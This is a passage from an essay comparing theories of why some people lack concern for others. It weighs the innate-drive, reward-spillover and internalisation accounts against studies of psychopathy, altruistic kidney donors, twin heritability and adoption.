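| Innate social drives (Byrnes) | A weak response to others' feelings, while learning about one's own rewards may be normal |
| Spillover (Millidge) | Learning from reward and punishment in general |
| Internalisation (Barnett, Zarncke) | A childhood in which kindness brought little reward |

Because arousal multiplies sympathy in Byrnes's model, weak arousal alone could stop someone from helping. The planner described earlier, which gives up 0.1 to bring another agent 10, helps if it counts a fraction 0.015 of that gain (0.15) as its own. With half the arousal, it would count only 0.0075 of the gain (0.075), which is less than it gives up, so it wouldn't help even though it bore the other agent no ill will.

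The findings on arousal fit this quite well. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to men in prison and recorded how much they sweated, a standard measure of arousal. Psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures, so they were not unresponsive in general.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking or hurting another. Brain areas that are active when a person feels touch or pain responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Apparently, psychopathic people can simulate others' feelings but don't usually do so unprompted. This counts against the view that shared representations are enough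 to produce concern.

Unusually altruistic people also differ from others on these measures. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, treat human behaviour as a spectrum from selfish to selfless, with its own genetics and brain circuits. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger had a larger right amygdala than other people, and that it responded more to frightened faces. Marsh's earlier work had found a weaker response to such faces in young people with callous traits.

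Millidge's prediction has support too. David Lykken reported in 1957 that psychopathic people were slower than others to learn to avoid electric shocks, and later studies have often found that they keep making choices that lose them money. Their problem with punishment therefore extends beyond other people's pain. But other evidence does not fit a reward system that is weak in every respect. In 2010, Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues found that people with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine in response to amphetamine and had stronger brain responses when they expected money. Callous traits did not show this link. Impulsiveness and callousness may well have separate causes, in which case evidence about rewards for oneself is mainly relevant to impulsiveness.

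Psychopathy may also change how people respond to the example others set. Jin et al. (2026) studied how the size and variability of other people's donations affect how much a person gives, and identified psychopathy as a key factor in why some people are swayed more than others. If Barnett is right that people absorb morals from those around them, a person who responds differently to others' conduct would absorb different morals from the same society.

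In twin studies, genes account for much of the variation in callousness. In a 2005 study of seven-year-olds, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated the heritability of extreme callousness at 67% and found no detectable effect of the shared family environment. Antisocial behaviour was 81% heritable in callous children and 30% heritable in other children. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that callous people simply learned that kindness isn't rewarded, although a child's inherited temperament can also change how others treat the child. In 2018, Rebecca Waller and colleagues compared identical twins and found more callousness in the twin who had received harsher and less affectionate parenting. Byrnes objects that, in such studies, the more difficult twin may have provoked the harshness.

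Adoption studies avoid part of this objection, because the parents who pass on the genes are not those who raise the child. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children and reported in 2016 that those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, although these mothers had had little or no contact with them. Where the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child, the inherited risk no longer predicted callousness. Some children seem to be born less responsive to others and to need encouragement that most children can do without. Observations at 27 months cannot show whether those children came to care about other people or only about the encouragement. To find out, researchers would have to follow them into adulthood, when they are no longer praised for being kind.
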